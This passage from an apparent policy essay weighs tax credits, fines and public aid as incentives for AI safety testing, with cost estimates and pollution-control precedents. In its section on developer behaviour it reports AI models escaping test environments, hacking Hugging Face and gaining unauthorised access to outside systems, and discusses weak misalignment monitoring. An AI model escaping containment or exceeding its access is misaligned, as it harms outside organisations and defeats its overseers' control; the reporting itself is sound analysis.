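| Chance doubled to 60 percent | $2.5 million | $0.6 million | $1.9 million |
| Fine certain | $2.5 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| $3 million fine, New York's maximum for repeat violations | $2.5 million | $0.9 million | $1.6 million |
| $10 million fine | $2.5 million | $3 million | Nothing |

The credit encourages thorough testing about as much as tripling the fine would. The state would have to raise the chance of a fine from 30 to about 93 percent to get the same effect through enforcement alone. If fines are capped at $1 million, even a certain fine would cost this developer less than the thorough test. The cap applies to each violation, so a developer that skips the thorough test on three models could be fined three times, but it would also save three times as much.

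The $10 million fine in the last row was the maximum penalty in an earlier version of SB 53, before amendments cut it to $1 million, according to the California Legislature analysis. In this example, the larger fine would have made the thorough version worthwhile even for a developer that cared nothing for safety or reputation. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $5 billion in sales, the maximum is $150 million, and a 2 percent chance of paying it outweighs the cost of the test.

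Fines also cost the Treasury nothing, while a credit pays every developer that does the thorough version, including those that would have done it anyway. Suppose eight developers face this choice, and their other motives are worth $0.5 million, $1 million and so on, in steps of $0.5 million, up to $4 million. Four of them do the thorough version without a credit, and five do it with one. The Treasury pays $625,000 to each of the five, or $3.125 million in total, for one additional test improvement that costs $2.5 million. That is $1.25 for each extra dollar of safety work. If the credit also covers the thin version, which costs each of the eight developers $1 million, the Treasury pays another $2 million and the cost per extra dollar rises to $2.05.

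Vague duties are therefore a reason to subsidise the extra cost of running a thorough test instead of a minimal one, but not the cost of the minimal test, which all eight developers would run anyway.

Unlike a fine, a credit doesn't depend on anyone catching a violation, and Congress can enact it without waiting for California to raise its penalties. Larger fines may also lead companies to promise less in their frameworks.

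The example leaves out delay, which may matter more than the cost of the test, and probably does for a developer racing a rival to release a model. A thorough test can hold up a release, and a tax credit doesn't cover lost sales. If the three extra weeks cost this developer another $5 million, its other motives for testing must be worth $7.2 million without the credit and about $6.6 million with it. The credit still saves $625,000, but that closes only 9 percent of the gap instead of 28 percent.

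Governments can also make compliance cheaper by providing help instead of money. *Public Technological Aid to Support Compliance to Environmental Standards* (Stranlund, 1997) models such help for firms that must meet pollution rules. In the condition above, technological aid lowers *K* itself. Suppose a public laboratory builds a secure environment for testing AI agents, and using it cuts the extra cost of the thorough version from $2.5 million to $1.875 million. Each developer then faces the same choice as under the 25 percent credit. For the eight developers, the laboratory would cost the government less than the credit if it cost under $3.125 million.

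Such aid can replace some enforcement. Without it, a developer whose other motives are worth $2 million will pay for the thorough version only if it faces at least a 50 percent chance of a $1 million fine. If aid lowers the extra cost to $1.875 million, the developer will pay without the threat of a fine. A credit has the same effect, so a state with few investigators might reasonably welcome either. Another advantage of shared equipment is that the government can choose what to build, whereas a developer claiming a credit chooses which tests to run and how to run them.

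### How have developers and regulators behaved so far?

The most specific allegation under SB 53 concerns a promise that looks easy to keep. In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which the act requires. The company promised to assess each new model for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and to assign a risk tier from one to three for each danger. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

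The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI violated the act at least three times. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that the act requires companies to follow their own rules, but "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". OpenAI says it is confident it complies. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million.

A credit would probably not have prevented most of this. OpenAI had already tested the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra that framework's highest rating for cyber risk. Publishing a tier based on existing results costs very little, so a 25 percent discount would hardly matter. Loss of control may be an exception. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk, so OpenAI may have skipped the testing as well as the published tier. Testing whether a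 model would escape its developer's control is difficult, and a credit might have made a serious attempt more likely.

The omission became more obvious that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet. The models hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

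The act's definition of a critical safety incident explains why. Loss of control or theft of model weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only on the scale of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The legislative analysis shows that amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused harm. The duty to report within 15 days is precise, but it did not require OpenAI to report the hack, so any work the company did to investigate it and tell others about it went beyond that duty.

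Only California's attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, so a watchdog that finds a breach cannot sue under the act. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. In late September he told an audience that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He subpoenaed OpenAI at about the same time (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

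California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026) and accuses it of withholding information from investigators (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). Johnson mentions no claim under SB 53, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

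If the case does rest on older and more general laws, a developer deciding how carefully to isolate a test must consider more than the $1 million cap, because SB 53's duties add to those in other laws. The developer could also face a long lawsuit, an order to change its practices and a lot of bad publicity. These possibilities raise *R*, and as *R* rises, a larger share of the credit goes to developers that would have done the thorough version anyway.

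There is less evidence from Europe because the EU's AI Office had held its enforcement powers for only four months by early December, which is little time to open a case, let alone finish one. Until the office acts, developers can only guess how much testing it will consider adequate.

The summer's incidents also show that doing more testing does not always improve its quality. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both reached outside systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A credit based on spending would have rewarded these tests at the same rate as properly isolated ones.

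Anthropic's search for these cases shows how much quality can vary within a single task. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, it came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained the fourth incident. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, narrowed them to 9.2 million and had Claude review those. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

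SB 53 doesn't specify how many transcripts a developer must search. The wider search cost more, and a credit would have made it cheaper, but Anthropic did it without one. The prospect of an outside reader also seems to have helped, since preparing for METR led Anthropic to discover the missing transcripts.

METR's reviews give the best evidence on how good the resulting risk assessments are. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate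 for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. Other METR reviews reached similar conclusions about a different danger, AI systems automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. With much more access to internal data, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed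 in November that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

This does not show that Anthropic broke the law, because SB 53 sets no standard for how convincing a risk assessment must be. Some of the work may not be legally required, since Anthropic keeps a voluntary safety policy alongside its compliance framework. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin calls the compliance framework weaker than the voluntary policy and objects that it has no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company needs this arrangement for flexibility.

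There is clearly room for better work above the legal minimum. Anthropic scored highest of the 12 companies whose frameworks SaferAI assessed, and METR still found its case inadequate, so other developers probably have at least as much room to improve. Money could pay for some of the improvement, such as closer monitoring and longer tests. But METR also found that the case lacked a reliable way to establish that a model is not misaligned, and developers cannot buy one because nobody has invented it. Inventing one is basic alignment research, which a credit could cover even if it excluded every test that the law requires.

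## How heavy is the compliance burden, and who carries it?

A government might want to share the cost of mandated safety work even if doing so adds little safety. Supporters of relief argue that compliance costs are largely fixed. A company needs much the same legal advice, records and test procedures whether it has ten customers or ten thousand, so a small company spends a larger share of its revenue on them. As a result, they argue, some small companies will stay out of the market, and those that enter will have engineers writing documentation when they could be doing research.

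Before the AI Act was drafted, the US Chamber of Commerce warned the EU that many small companies lack the time or resources for an approval process, and would either avoid high-risk uses of AI or launch their products abroad (quoted in the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). Intellera (2022), a consultancy, supports regulation as the way to trustworthy AI but worries that high compliance costs could cripple smaller European firms.

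A credit could change a company's decision to enter a market. Suppose a start-up expects to earn €300,000 from a new recruitment tool before compliance costs, and complying costs €330,000. It would lose €30,000, so it stays out. A 20 percent credit cuts the compliance cost to €264,000, and the start-up goes ahead because it now expects a profit of €36,000. Customers get a new product and established companies face a new competitor, but this isn't extra safety in the sense used in the earlier sections, because the tool wouldn't exist without the credit.

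### What do frontier developers pay?

The most detailed estimate for frontier models is now three years old. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo by an AI policy nonprofit, priced compliance with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models. It first estimated what a company invests in building a model, including chips, other hardware, energy and a year of salaries, and then added up three compliance costs.

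The memo's estimate for internal testing was based on five extra full-time staff working for three months at San Francisco salaries, two of them highly paid research scientists or professional attackers. The estimated cost was €362,500 for a model trained with 10^24 operations, with the work taking a third longer for each tenfold increase in computing. Outside evaluation added about €101,000 for the same model, or €410,000 for one trained with 10^26 operations. Documentation and a quality management system (a company's internal procedures for checking its own compliance) added a flat €360,000.

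| Training computation | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34 percent |
| 10^25 operations | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42 percent |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 operations | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22 percent |
| 10^26 operations | €2.0 billion | €1.4 million | 0.07 percent |

The table supports the claim about fixed costs. Investment rises 33-fold from the first row to the last, while the compliance cost less than doubles. But even the smallest of these developers would have spent less than 1.5 percent of its investment on compliance.

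These figures don't show the cost of today's law, because legislators replaced Article 28b before they passed the AI Act. They are also rough, and the memo itself calls the calculations back-of-the-envelope. The estimate covers only work beyond what developers already did, so it excludes their existing testing teams. It also excludes the cost of delaying a release. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and published the memo as the final negotiations approached, but some of the assumptions it chose raised the estimate, such as a failed first evaluation that the developer has to pay to repeat.

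The memo was written before the Code of Practice existed, and its estimate seems too low, because five people for a few months is a small team for the testing that the Code now describes. Still, the estimate would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion. If the true cost for the largest model were twenty times higher, it would be €28 million, or 1.4 percent of the investment.

The American acts probably cost less to obey than Article 28b would have, because they let developers choose most of their own tests. The main new expense is Illinois's independent audit, which no developer needs before 2028. The acts also exempt smaller firms from their main duties, which apply only above $500 million in revenue. For a company just over that threshold, The Future Society's highest cost estimate would be about 0.3 percent of annual revenue.

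### What do providers of high-risk systems pay?

The EU's high-risk rules have no such revenue threshold, so they will apply even to a company with twelve employees that sells software for ranking job applicants.

The most frequently cited estimate of the cost of these rules is about €29,000 per system, from the European Commission's support study. The study used the Standard Cost Model, which lists the tasks a law creates, estimates how long each takes from standard tables, and multiplies that time by the cost of labour. It covered five requirements: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness and accuracy. Record-keeping and information for users make up about €8,000 of the total. The remaining €21,000 or so is mostly for engineering, which more plausibly counts as safety research.

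The think tank CEPS carried out the study with two consultancies in late 2020. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) explains that the €29,000 estimate equals 17 percent of the cost of a system, which implies an average system cost of about €170,000. The full amount applies only to a company that previously did none of the required work. For companies that follow standard business procedures, the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) puts the maximum at around €10,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification in some cases. On these figures, nearly two-thirds of the €29,000 pays for work that such companies do anyway.

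*How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the act, used the same study to reach a far higher total: €10.9 billion a year for European businesses by 2025, and €31 billion over five years. CEPS replied that the think tank had applied the 17 percent to all spending on AI, when only about a tenth of systems would be high-risk, and had ignored what companies already do. Correcting the first error alone would cut the €31 billion to about €3 billion. CEPS also objected that the think tank had treated whole sectors as high-risk. In education, for example, the draft act covered systems that assess students or decide admissions, but not most other software a school might buy.

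CEPS has the better argument there, but its critics had a stronger case about small companies. The €29,000 figure excludes the quality management system, which CEPS estimated would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up from scratch and another €71,400 a year to maintain. The Center for Data Innovation appears to have added the top of that range to a year's maintenance to get its widely repeated figure of €400,000 for a small business. Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, assumed that an average smaller European firm makes a 10 percent profit on €10 million in turnover, and concluded that a cost of that size would reduce its profits by 40 percent.

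Commission staff had left the cost of quality management systems out of the impact assessment. According to Wired's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), they explained that most companies making AI systems already have quality management systems, so including the cost would be "misleading". That is reasonable for a maker of medical devices, which needs such a system under other laws, but less convincing for a new company selling recruitment software. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* gives costs of €320,000 to €600,000 at the start, and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, for a company of 50 people whose AI tool falls under the rules for regulated products.

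A company's bill therefore depends mainly on what it already has in place. It might be €10,000 for an established manufacturer and more than €350,000 for a start-up with its first product. Averages and totals hide this difference, and the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* criticises the European study for estimating total costs without examining whether small firms bear a disproportionate share. Nobody can yet check the estimates against actual costs. The European Commission conceded in November 2025 that it had no reliable calculations of compliance costs because most of the act did not yet apply, and the high-risk rules still do not apply.

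### What would a 20 percent credit be worth?

A company has to spend money to claim a credit. It must separate qualifying work from other work, keep time records, and often hire an accountant who can defend the claim in an audit. If this cost is fixed, a claim is worth making only when qualifying spending exceeds the cost divided by the credit rate. With a 20 percent credit and a €5,000 preparation cost, the company breaks even at €25,000 of qualifying spending.

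The table applies a 20 percent credit to the estimates above. The costs of preparing a claim are assumptions, and each company is assumed to owe enough tax to use the credit in full.

| Company | Mandated spending | Credit | Cost of the claim | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small provider that already follows good practice | €10,000 | €2,000 | €5,000 | None, so it doesn't claim |
| Small provider starting from nothing, but with a quality management system | €29,000 | €5,800 | €5,000 | €800 |
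| Small provider that must also set up a quality management system, at the upper estimate | €359,000 | €71,800 | €5,000 | €66,800 |
| Frontier developer, at The Future Society's highest estimate | €1.4 million | €280,000 | €50,000 | €230,000 |

Supporters of relief have companies like the third in mind, and the credit would help it considerably. But most of the money would be for setting up management procedures, which a credit for safety research might well exclude. If the credit covered only the €21,000 of engineering, it would be worth €4,200, less than the cost of claiming it. A start-up without profits would also have to wait for its money unless the credit were refundable.

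The frontier developer would gain more in cash, but its €280,000 credit is only about 0.014 percent of what it invested in the model. The developer in the earlier examples, with $40 million of mandated work, would receive $8 million, which is more than a thousand small providers would receive in total at €5,800 each. A credit limited to frontier developers, as Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed, would give nothing to the companies with the strongest case for relief. A broader American credit would still not help European start-ups that owe no American tax.

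### Relief without cash

The EU eased the rules for smaller companies instead of paying them to comply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, also extended several concessions to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology companies, describes them as having fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover.

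Small firms and small mid-caps can now use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and the bodies that certify products must accept it. Quality management must be proportionate to a company's size. The regulation also lets all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way. Previously, only firms with fewer than ten employees could do this. The change addresses the largest cost in the estimates. The European Commission expected about 7,000 more companies to qualify but did not estimate the saving, and the details depend on guidelines it has to write.

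It did estimate the savings from simpler documents. It assumed they would cut the €8,000 cost of documentation and information by a quarter, saving a small mid-cap €2,000 per system. A 20 percent credit on the same €8,000 would be worth €1,600, before the cost of claiming it. The simpler documents would therefore save the company more than the credit, and taxpayers wouldn't pay for the saving.

Technical standards may be worth even more. They specify how to comply, which companies must otherwise work out with their lawyers. The Commission estimated that missing standards raise compliance costs by an average of 34 percent, based on a survey of 44 organisations that had pledged to comply early. That would raise a €29,000 cost to about €38,900, and a 20 percent credit would reduce it only to €31,100. The survey was small and nearly half of the respondents had more than 750 employees, so the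 34 percent figure is rough.

Small companies also seem to want clarity more than money. When the Commission asked a panel of them about their difficulties with the act, 30 percent named uncertainty about its scope and the rules that applied to them, and 18 percent named access to standards, guidance and other tools. Only 12 percent mentioned a lack of resources. But most of them had not yet paid for compliance when they answered, and money may matter more to them once they have.

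Governments can also help companies do the compliance work. The EU funds advice centres and testing facilities that small companies can use. According to an analysis summarised on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform website, these reduce a small firm's compliance costs from €301,200 to €229,444. That 24 percent saving is slightly more than a 20 percent credit would provide, though the public still pays for the centres. The regulation adds the option of an EU-level sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test systems before selling them, and gives smaller firms priority. It also pushes back the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027.

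Lowering fines is another form of relief, but it saves nothing for a company that obeys the law. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small mid-caps now face whichever is lower, as small firms already did. For a small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover, the maximum falls from €15 million to €3 million. If the company sees a 2 percent chance of paying the maximum, its expected fine drops from €300,000 to €60,000, well below the cost of setting up a quality management system. Lower fines therefore weaken the incentive to comply, which a credit would strengthen.

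Many critics think the package achieved little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gained time. She considers the act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, and most of them remain. ACT welcomed the concessions for small mid-caps but pointed out that a later deadline doesn't reduce the eventual cost of compliance. It had also asked for practical tools and templates but got mostly changes to the legal text.

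The headline savings are cosmetic, but the simplified documents and quality management are more than that. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission expected its proposal to save up to €429.5 million a year. More than half of that would come from dropping a duty to train staff in AI, but the final law kept a softer version of the duty. Another €68 million to €204 million would come from waiting for standards, and only €2.5 million from simpler documents for small mid-caps. The Commission made no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical.

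Consumer and civil society groups object that delays and exemptions weaken protection. The main advantage of a credit over postponement is that the company still has to do the work. The EU postponed its rules for recruitment software by 16 months, and during that time the software's makers save money partly by not doing things the law would have required.

### A tax credit for obeying the law

The United States has paid small businesses to meet a legal duty since 1990. The Americans with Disabilities Act, passed that year, requires businesses open to the public to remove barriers to disabled customers where this is readily achievable, and larger employers to accommodate disabled workers. Congress added the disabled access credit, section 44 of the tax code, to help small firms with the cost. Only spending that helps a business comply with the act qualifies, so the credit is the reverse of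 a regulatory surplus test, which excludes spending the law requires. Congress later took a similar approach with small oil refiners that had to make cleaner diesel.

A business can claim the disabled access credit if in the previous year it had no more than $1 million in gross receipts or no more than 30 full-time employees. The credit covers half of its spending between $250 and $10,250, for a maximum of $5,000 a year. That spending can include ramps, sign-language interpreters and documents in Braille. These limits exclude large companies and keep each claim small.

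Few businesses have used the credit. *Business Tax Incentives* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that about one in 700 corporations and about one in 1,600 individual taxpayers with a business claimed it in 1999. Use among eligible businesses was higher, because those figures include companies too large to qualify and companies with nothing to spend on access that year. Businesses and experts told the auditors that many owners had never heard of the incentives or thought that qualifying would take too much effort. The auditors also found too little evidence to establish whether the incentives had worked.

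A safety credit on the same terms would give a small provider $5,000 towards its first $10,250 of compliance work, a higher rate than 20 percent. A frontier developer would get nothing. But if the credit were as complicated to claim as an ordinary research credit, accounting fees could use up most of the $5,000.

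## What happened when governments paid for mandatory pollution control?

American governments have helped companies pay for mandatory pollution control since the 1960s. Oregon created a tax credit in 1967, and Congress created a faster tax write-off in 1969. Texas later exempted pollution equipment from property tax, and Congress added a credit for small oil refiners. Under all four schemes, a company could claim tax relief on equipment that the law required it to install, and sometimes the equipment qualified only because the law required it. Emission-offset programmes, by contrast, refuse credit for reductions that the law requires.

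It is much easier to find out what these schemes paid for than whether they reduced pollution. The legal duty and the tax relief usually applied to the same equipment, so either could have caused a fall in pollution.

### Fast write-offs, from 1969

Companies normally deduct the cost of equipment over its useful life. Section 169 of the tax code, which Congress added in the Tax Reform Act of 1969, let them deduct the cost of pollution control equipment over five years instead. A company that bought a $100,000 device with a ten-year life could deduct $20,000 a year for five years rather than $10,000 a year for ten. The total deduction was the same, so the subsidy was only the value of getting the tax savings sooner.

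The subsidy from the five-year write-off was small. In *Section 169 of the Internal Revenue Code* (1972), Givelber and Schaffer calculated it for a $1,000 device with a 15-year life, assuming a 48 percent tax rate and 5 percent interest. The write-off saved tax worth $414 in present value, while ordinary depreciation saved $367, so the subsidy was $47, or 4.7 percent of the price. For a device with an eight-year life, it was $7. The Treasury set useful lives by industry, so the same storage tank earned a larger subsidy at a paper mill than at a chemical plant.

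Congress had two reasons for the write-off. According to the Senate Finance Committee's report on the bill, the 1969 act also repealed a general investment tax credit, and legislators worried that companies would spend less on pollution control without it. The committees also said in their reports that industry was paying for something that partly benefited the public. They argued that easing the cost should encourage companies to cooperate in the "required efforts". Supporters of a credit for mandated AI safety work make much the same argument about burden and compliance.

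To qualify, a company needed certificates from a state agency and from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The act covered only physical treatment equipment at plants already operating before 1969. It excluded equipment that would pay for itself, for example by recovering chemicals the company could sell. In 1976 Congress made the write-off permanent and extended it to equipment that prevents pollution instead of treating it, according to EPA guidelines reproduced by CustomsMobile.

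Officials and lawyers disagreed about whether equipment had to be legally required to qualify under section 169. The state agency had to certify that the company had installed it "in conformity with the State program or requirements". The EPA took this to mean only that the equipment must not break state rules, so equipment installed voluntarily could also qualify. Givelber and Schaffer disagreed. They argued that Congress wanted to help companies acting under a legal duty, so only equipment that state law required should qualify. On their reading, section 169 was the reverse of a regulatory surplus test, which excludes anything the law already requires.

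They acknowledged that their reading had awkward results. Suppose a $250,000 machine would satisfy state law, but federal law requires a $1 million machine, and a company buys only the larger one. It could argue that state law required a quarter of its machine. But the act covered only an "identifiable" facility, and a quarter of a machine is hard to identify as a separate facility. An AI developer that runs one large test to satisfy both a legal duty and a stricter internal policy would have the same difficulty dividing its claim.

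Critics thought the write-off was too weak to change what companies did. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Tax incentives and the environment* (1971) points out that pollution equipment usually loses money, so a tax break only reduces the loss. Even with a 30 percent credit, far more generous than section 169, a $1 million investment would have cost a company $400,000 to $550,000 after tax. The article concludes that such a break could influence only a company already close to buying the equipment, and describes heavy enforcement costs as unlikely at the time.

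The earlier condition for when a developer runs a thorough test gives the same result. If a company gets a 4.7 percent subsidy on a $1 million scrubber, a device that removes pollutants from exhaust gas, the expected fine and the company's other motives must be worth $953,000 instead of $1 million to justify installing it, a difference that would change few decisions.

The write-off could also encourage the wrong solution. A power plant can cut its sulphur emissions by installing a scrubber or by burning cleaner fuel. According to figures cited in the Environmental Law Reporter, changing fuel was the cheapest method in more than half of cases, but section 169 did not cover fuel, labour or more careful operation. Givelber and Schaffer proposed replacing the write-off with a credit for a fixed share of all pollution control costs, refundable for companies that owed no tax. They thought direct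 grants would probably be simpler still.

Profitable companies gained most. A company without taxable income got no immediate benefit, and neither did a city that ran its own buses or incinerators. A minimum tax in the same act made this worse. In one of Givelber and Schaffer's examples, a company that claims a subsidy worth about $700 owes $1,525 in minimum tax as a result.

Limiting the relief to old plants was more defensible. The Senate committee argued that adding equipment to an existing plant usually costs more than building it into a new one. Givelber and Schaffer doubted that this justified giving new plants nothing, since regulators could demand less of old ones. They found a better argument in investors' expectations. Someone who built a paper mill expecting a 7 percent return, and now earned 5 percent because of a new law, had a real grievance, whereas an investor who built after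 the law passed knew about the cost and could have invested elsewhere.

The limit also gave companies a reason to keep old plants running. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Expenditures* (2006) says section 169 may have discouraged investment in new equipment. But the Clean Air Act had a similar effect because it set stricter rules for new plants than for existing ones, so it is hard to tell how much the tax relief contributed.

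In 2005 Congress extended the relief to newer coal-fired power plants, which could write off air pollution equipment over seven years. The Congressional Research Service expected this to help them meet new EPA limits on sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and mercury. The cost to the government has stayed low. The official estimate of lost revenue for 1974 was $115 million, and the Congressional Research Service's *Fossil Fuel Tax Benefits* (2026) puts the relief for coal plants at less than $250 million over five years.

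### Relief for small refiners, from 2004

In January 2001 the EPA published rules to cut the sulphur in diesel for road vehicles. They required 80 percent of this fuel to contain no more than 15 parts per million of sulphur by October 2006. Refiners needed expensive equipment to comply, and Congress gave the smaller ones two kinds of tax relief in 2004.

Federal law gave refiners two tax breaks for complying with an EPA rule on low-sulfur diesel. The U.S. Code's *§ 45H. Credit for production of low sulfur diesel fuel* sets a credit of 5 cents a gallon, up to 25 percent of what the refiner spent to comply. Under *§ 179B. Deduction for capital costs incurred*, a small refiner can deduct 75 percent of its capital costs immediately. An IRS procedure required a refiner claiming the credit to have a certificate that its spending would bring it into compliance with the EPA's rule, and no other spending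 counted.

Suppose a refiner spends $40 million on equipment and makes 20,000 barrels of low-sulphur diesel a day. The credit is worth $42,000 a day and reaches its $10 million limit after about eight months. The refiner can also deduct $30 million of the cost at once instead of over the usual ten years.

The relief was limited to companies with no more than 1,500 refinery employees and less than 205,000 barrels a day of refining capacity. It shrank gradually above 155,000 barrels, so a company with 180,000 barrels of capacity could claim up to 12.5 percent of its costs instead of 25 percent. Large refiners, which made most of the country's diesel, had to comply without the relief. The Congressional Research Service estimated the cost to the Treasury at less than $50 million a year from 2006 to 2010.

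Congress wanted to keep small refiners in business, and the relief made it less likely that the new rules would force them to close. In its assessment, the Congressional Research Service gives no figures for how many would otherwise have closed. It calls both measures "distortionary" because they compensate companies for the cost of regulation without correcting a market failure, and suggests that a tax on high-sulphur fuel would reduce pollution more efficiently. This is a fair criticism if the aim is cleaner air, but such a tax would have done little for a small refiner that couldn't afford the equipment.

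Some of the relief probably paid for equipment that refiners would have bought anyway. Congress passed the relief in 2004 but applied it from the beginning of 2003. A refiner that bought its equipment in 2003 received money for a decision it had already made, unless it had been counting on Congress to act.

### Oregon's credit

Oregon's credit lasted from 1967 until the late 2000s. The Oregon Administrative Rules describe its aim as encouraging companies to build pollution control facilities. At first, controlling pollution only had to be a substantial purpose of the equipment, but later versions of the law were stricter.

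Under the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Section 468.155* (2019), equipment could qualify if its principal purpose was to comply with a requirement from the state's environment department, the EPA or a regional air authority, or if its sole purpose was to control a substantial amount of pollution or waste. The Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 340-016-0060* sets out the compliance test first and uses the sole-purpose test as a fallback.

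Required equipment therefore qualified for the credit more easily than voluntary equipment. A factory filter that also recovered valuable metal could qualify if the state had ordered it and compliance was its main purpose. If the factory installed the same filter voluntarily, the metal recovery counted as a second purpose and the claim could fail. Under the same rules, a mandatory security test would qualify for an AI credit more easily than voluntary research that made a model both safer and more useful.

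Oregon Legislature's *HB 3500* draft from 2007 would have ended this difference by asking only whether equipment achieved an "environmental benefit".

Oregon's credit covered 50 percent of a facility's certified cost for older projects and 25 percent for projects that began between 2001 and 2003, according to the Oregon Revised Statutes' *Applicable percentage of certified cost of facility eligible for tax credit*. Under *ORS 315.304*, companies claimed it in instalments over the equipment's remaining useful life, up to ten years. For a $10 million scrubber with a ten-year life, the older rate gave a company $500,000 a year. At 5 percent interest, those payments have a present value of about $3.9 million, roughly eight times the $470,000 that section 169 would have given for the 15-year device in Givelber and Schaffer's example.

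A subsidy that large could persuade a company to install equipment voluntarily, but the company could get the same $5 million for a scrubber it had to install anyway.

### Texas's property tax exemption

Texas taxes business property, so installing a scrubber could raise a factory's tax bill every year. At an assumed rate of 2 percent, a $10 million scrubber would add $200,000 to the first year's bill. In November 1993 voters approved a constitutional amendment that let the legislature exempt pollution control equipment. *Pollution Control Equipment Exemption*, a guide from the local development agency Kilgore EDC, explains that the purpose was to keep compliance with environmental mandates from raising a plant's property taxes.

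According to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), the exemption covers property that a company uses "wholly or partly to meet or exceed" environmental rules. Equipment can therefore qualify whether it only meets a rule or goes beyond it. Land, buildings and machinery can count, but the state must separate the part that controls pollution from the part that produces goods. In 2001 the Texas Attorney General confirmed that the pollution-control part of new plants and cleaner production methods could qualify.

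Officials seem to have applied the exemption fairly narrowly at first. *TCEQ to Consider Pollution Control Equipment Tax Exemption Rules*, an article in County Progress, a magazine for county officials, says the state had generally limited the exemption to "legitimate, mandated" equipment. A 2007 law then required the state commission to add certain other facilities and methods to its list.

The exemption reduces the revenue of counties, school districts and other local bodies, but the state commission decides what qualifies. Under *Tex. Tax Code Section 11.31*, a local appraiser must accept the commission's decision that equipment controls pollution. Local governments, an environmental group and industry all have seats on the commission's advisory committee. The industry members represent oil and gas, electricity, chemicals and manufacturing, which suggests that these industries have the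 most to gain from the exemption.

Changes to environmental rules can affect what qualifies for the exemption. In March 2025 the EPA announced it would reconsider several rules, including limits on mercury from power plants and methane from oil and gas sites, and the Texas committee discussed the announcement. If the government repeals a rule and no other rule applies, a company that buys the same equipment afterwards may not qualify, because it may have no requirement to meet or exceed. Under a regulatory surplus test, repeal would instead make the equipment eligible.

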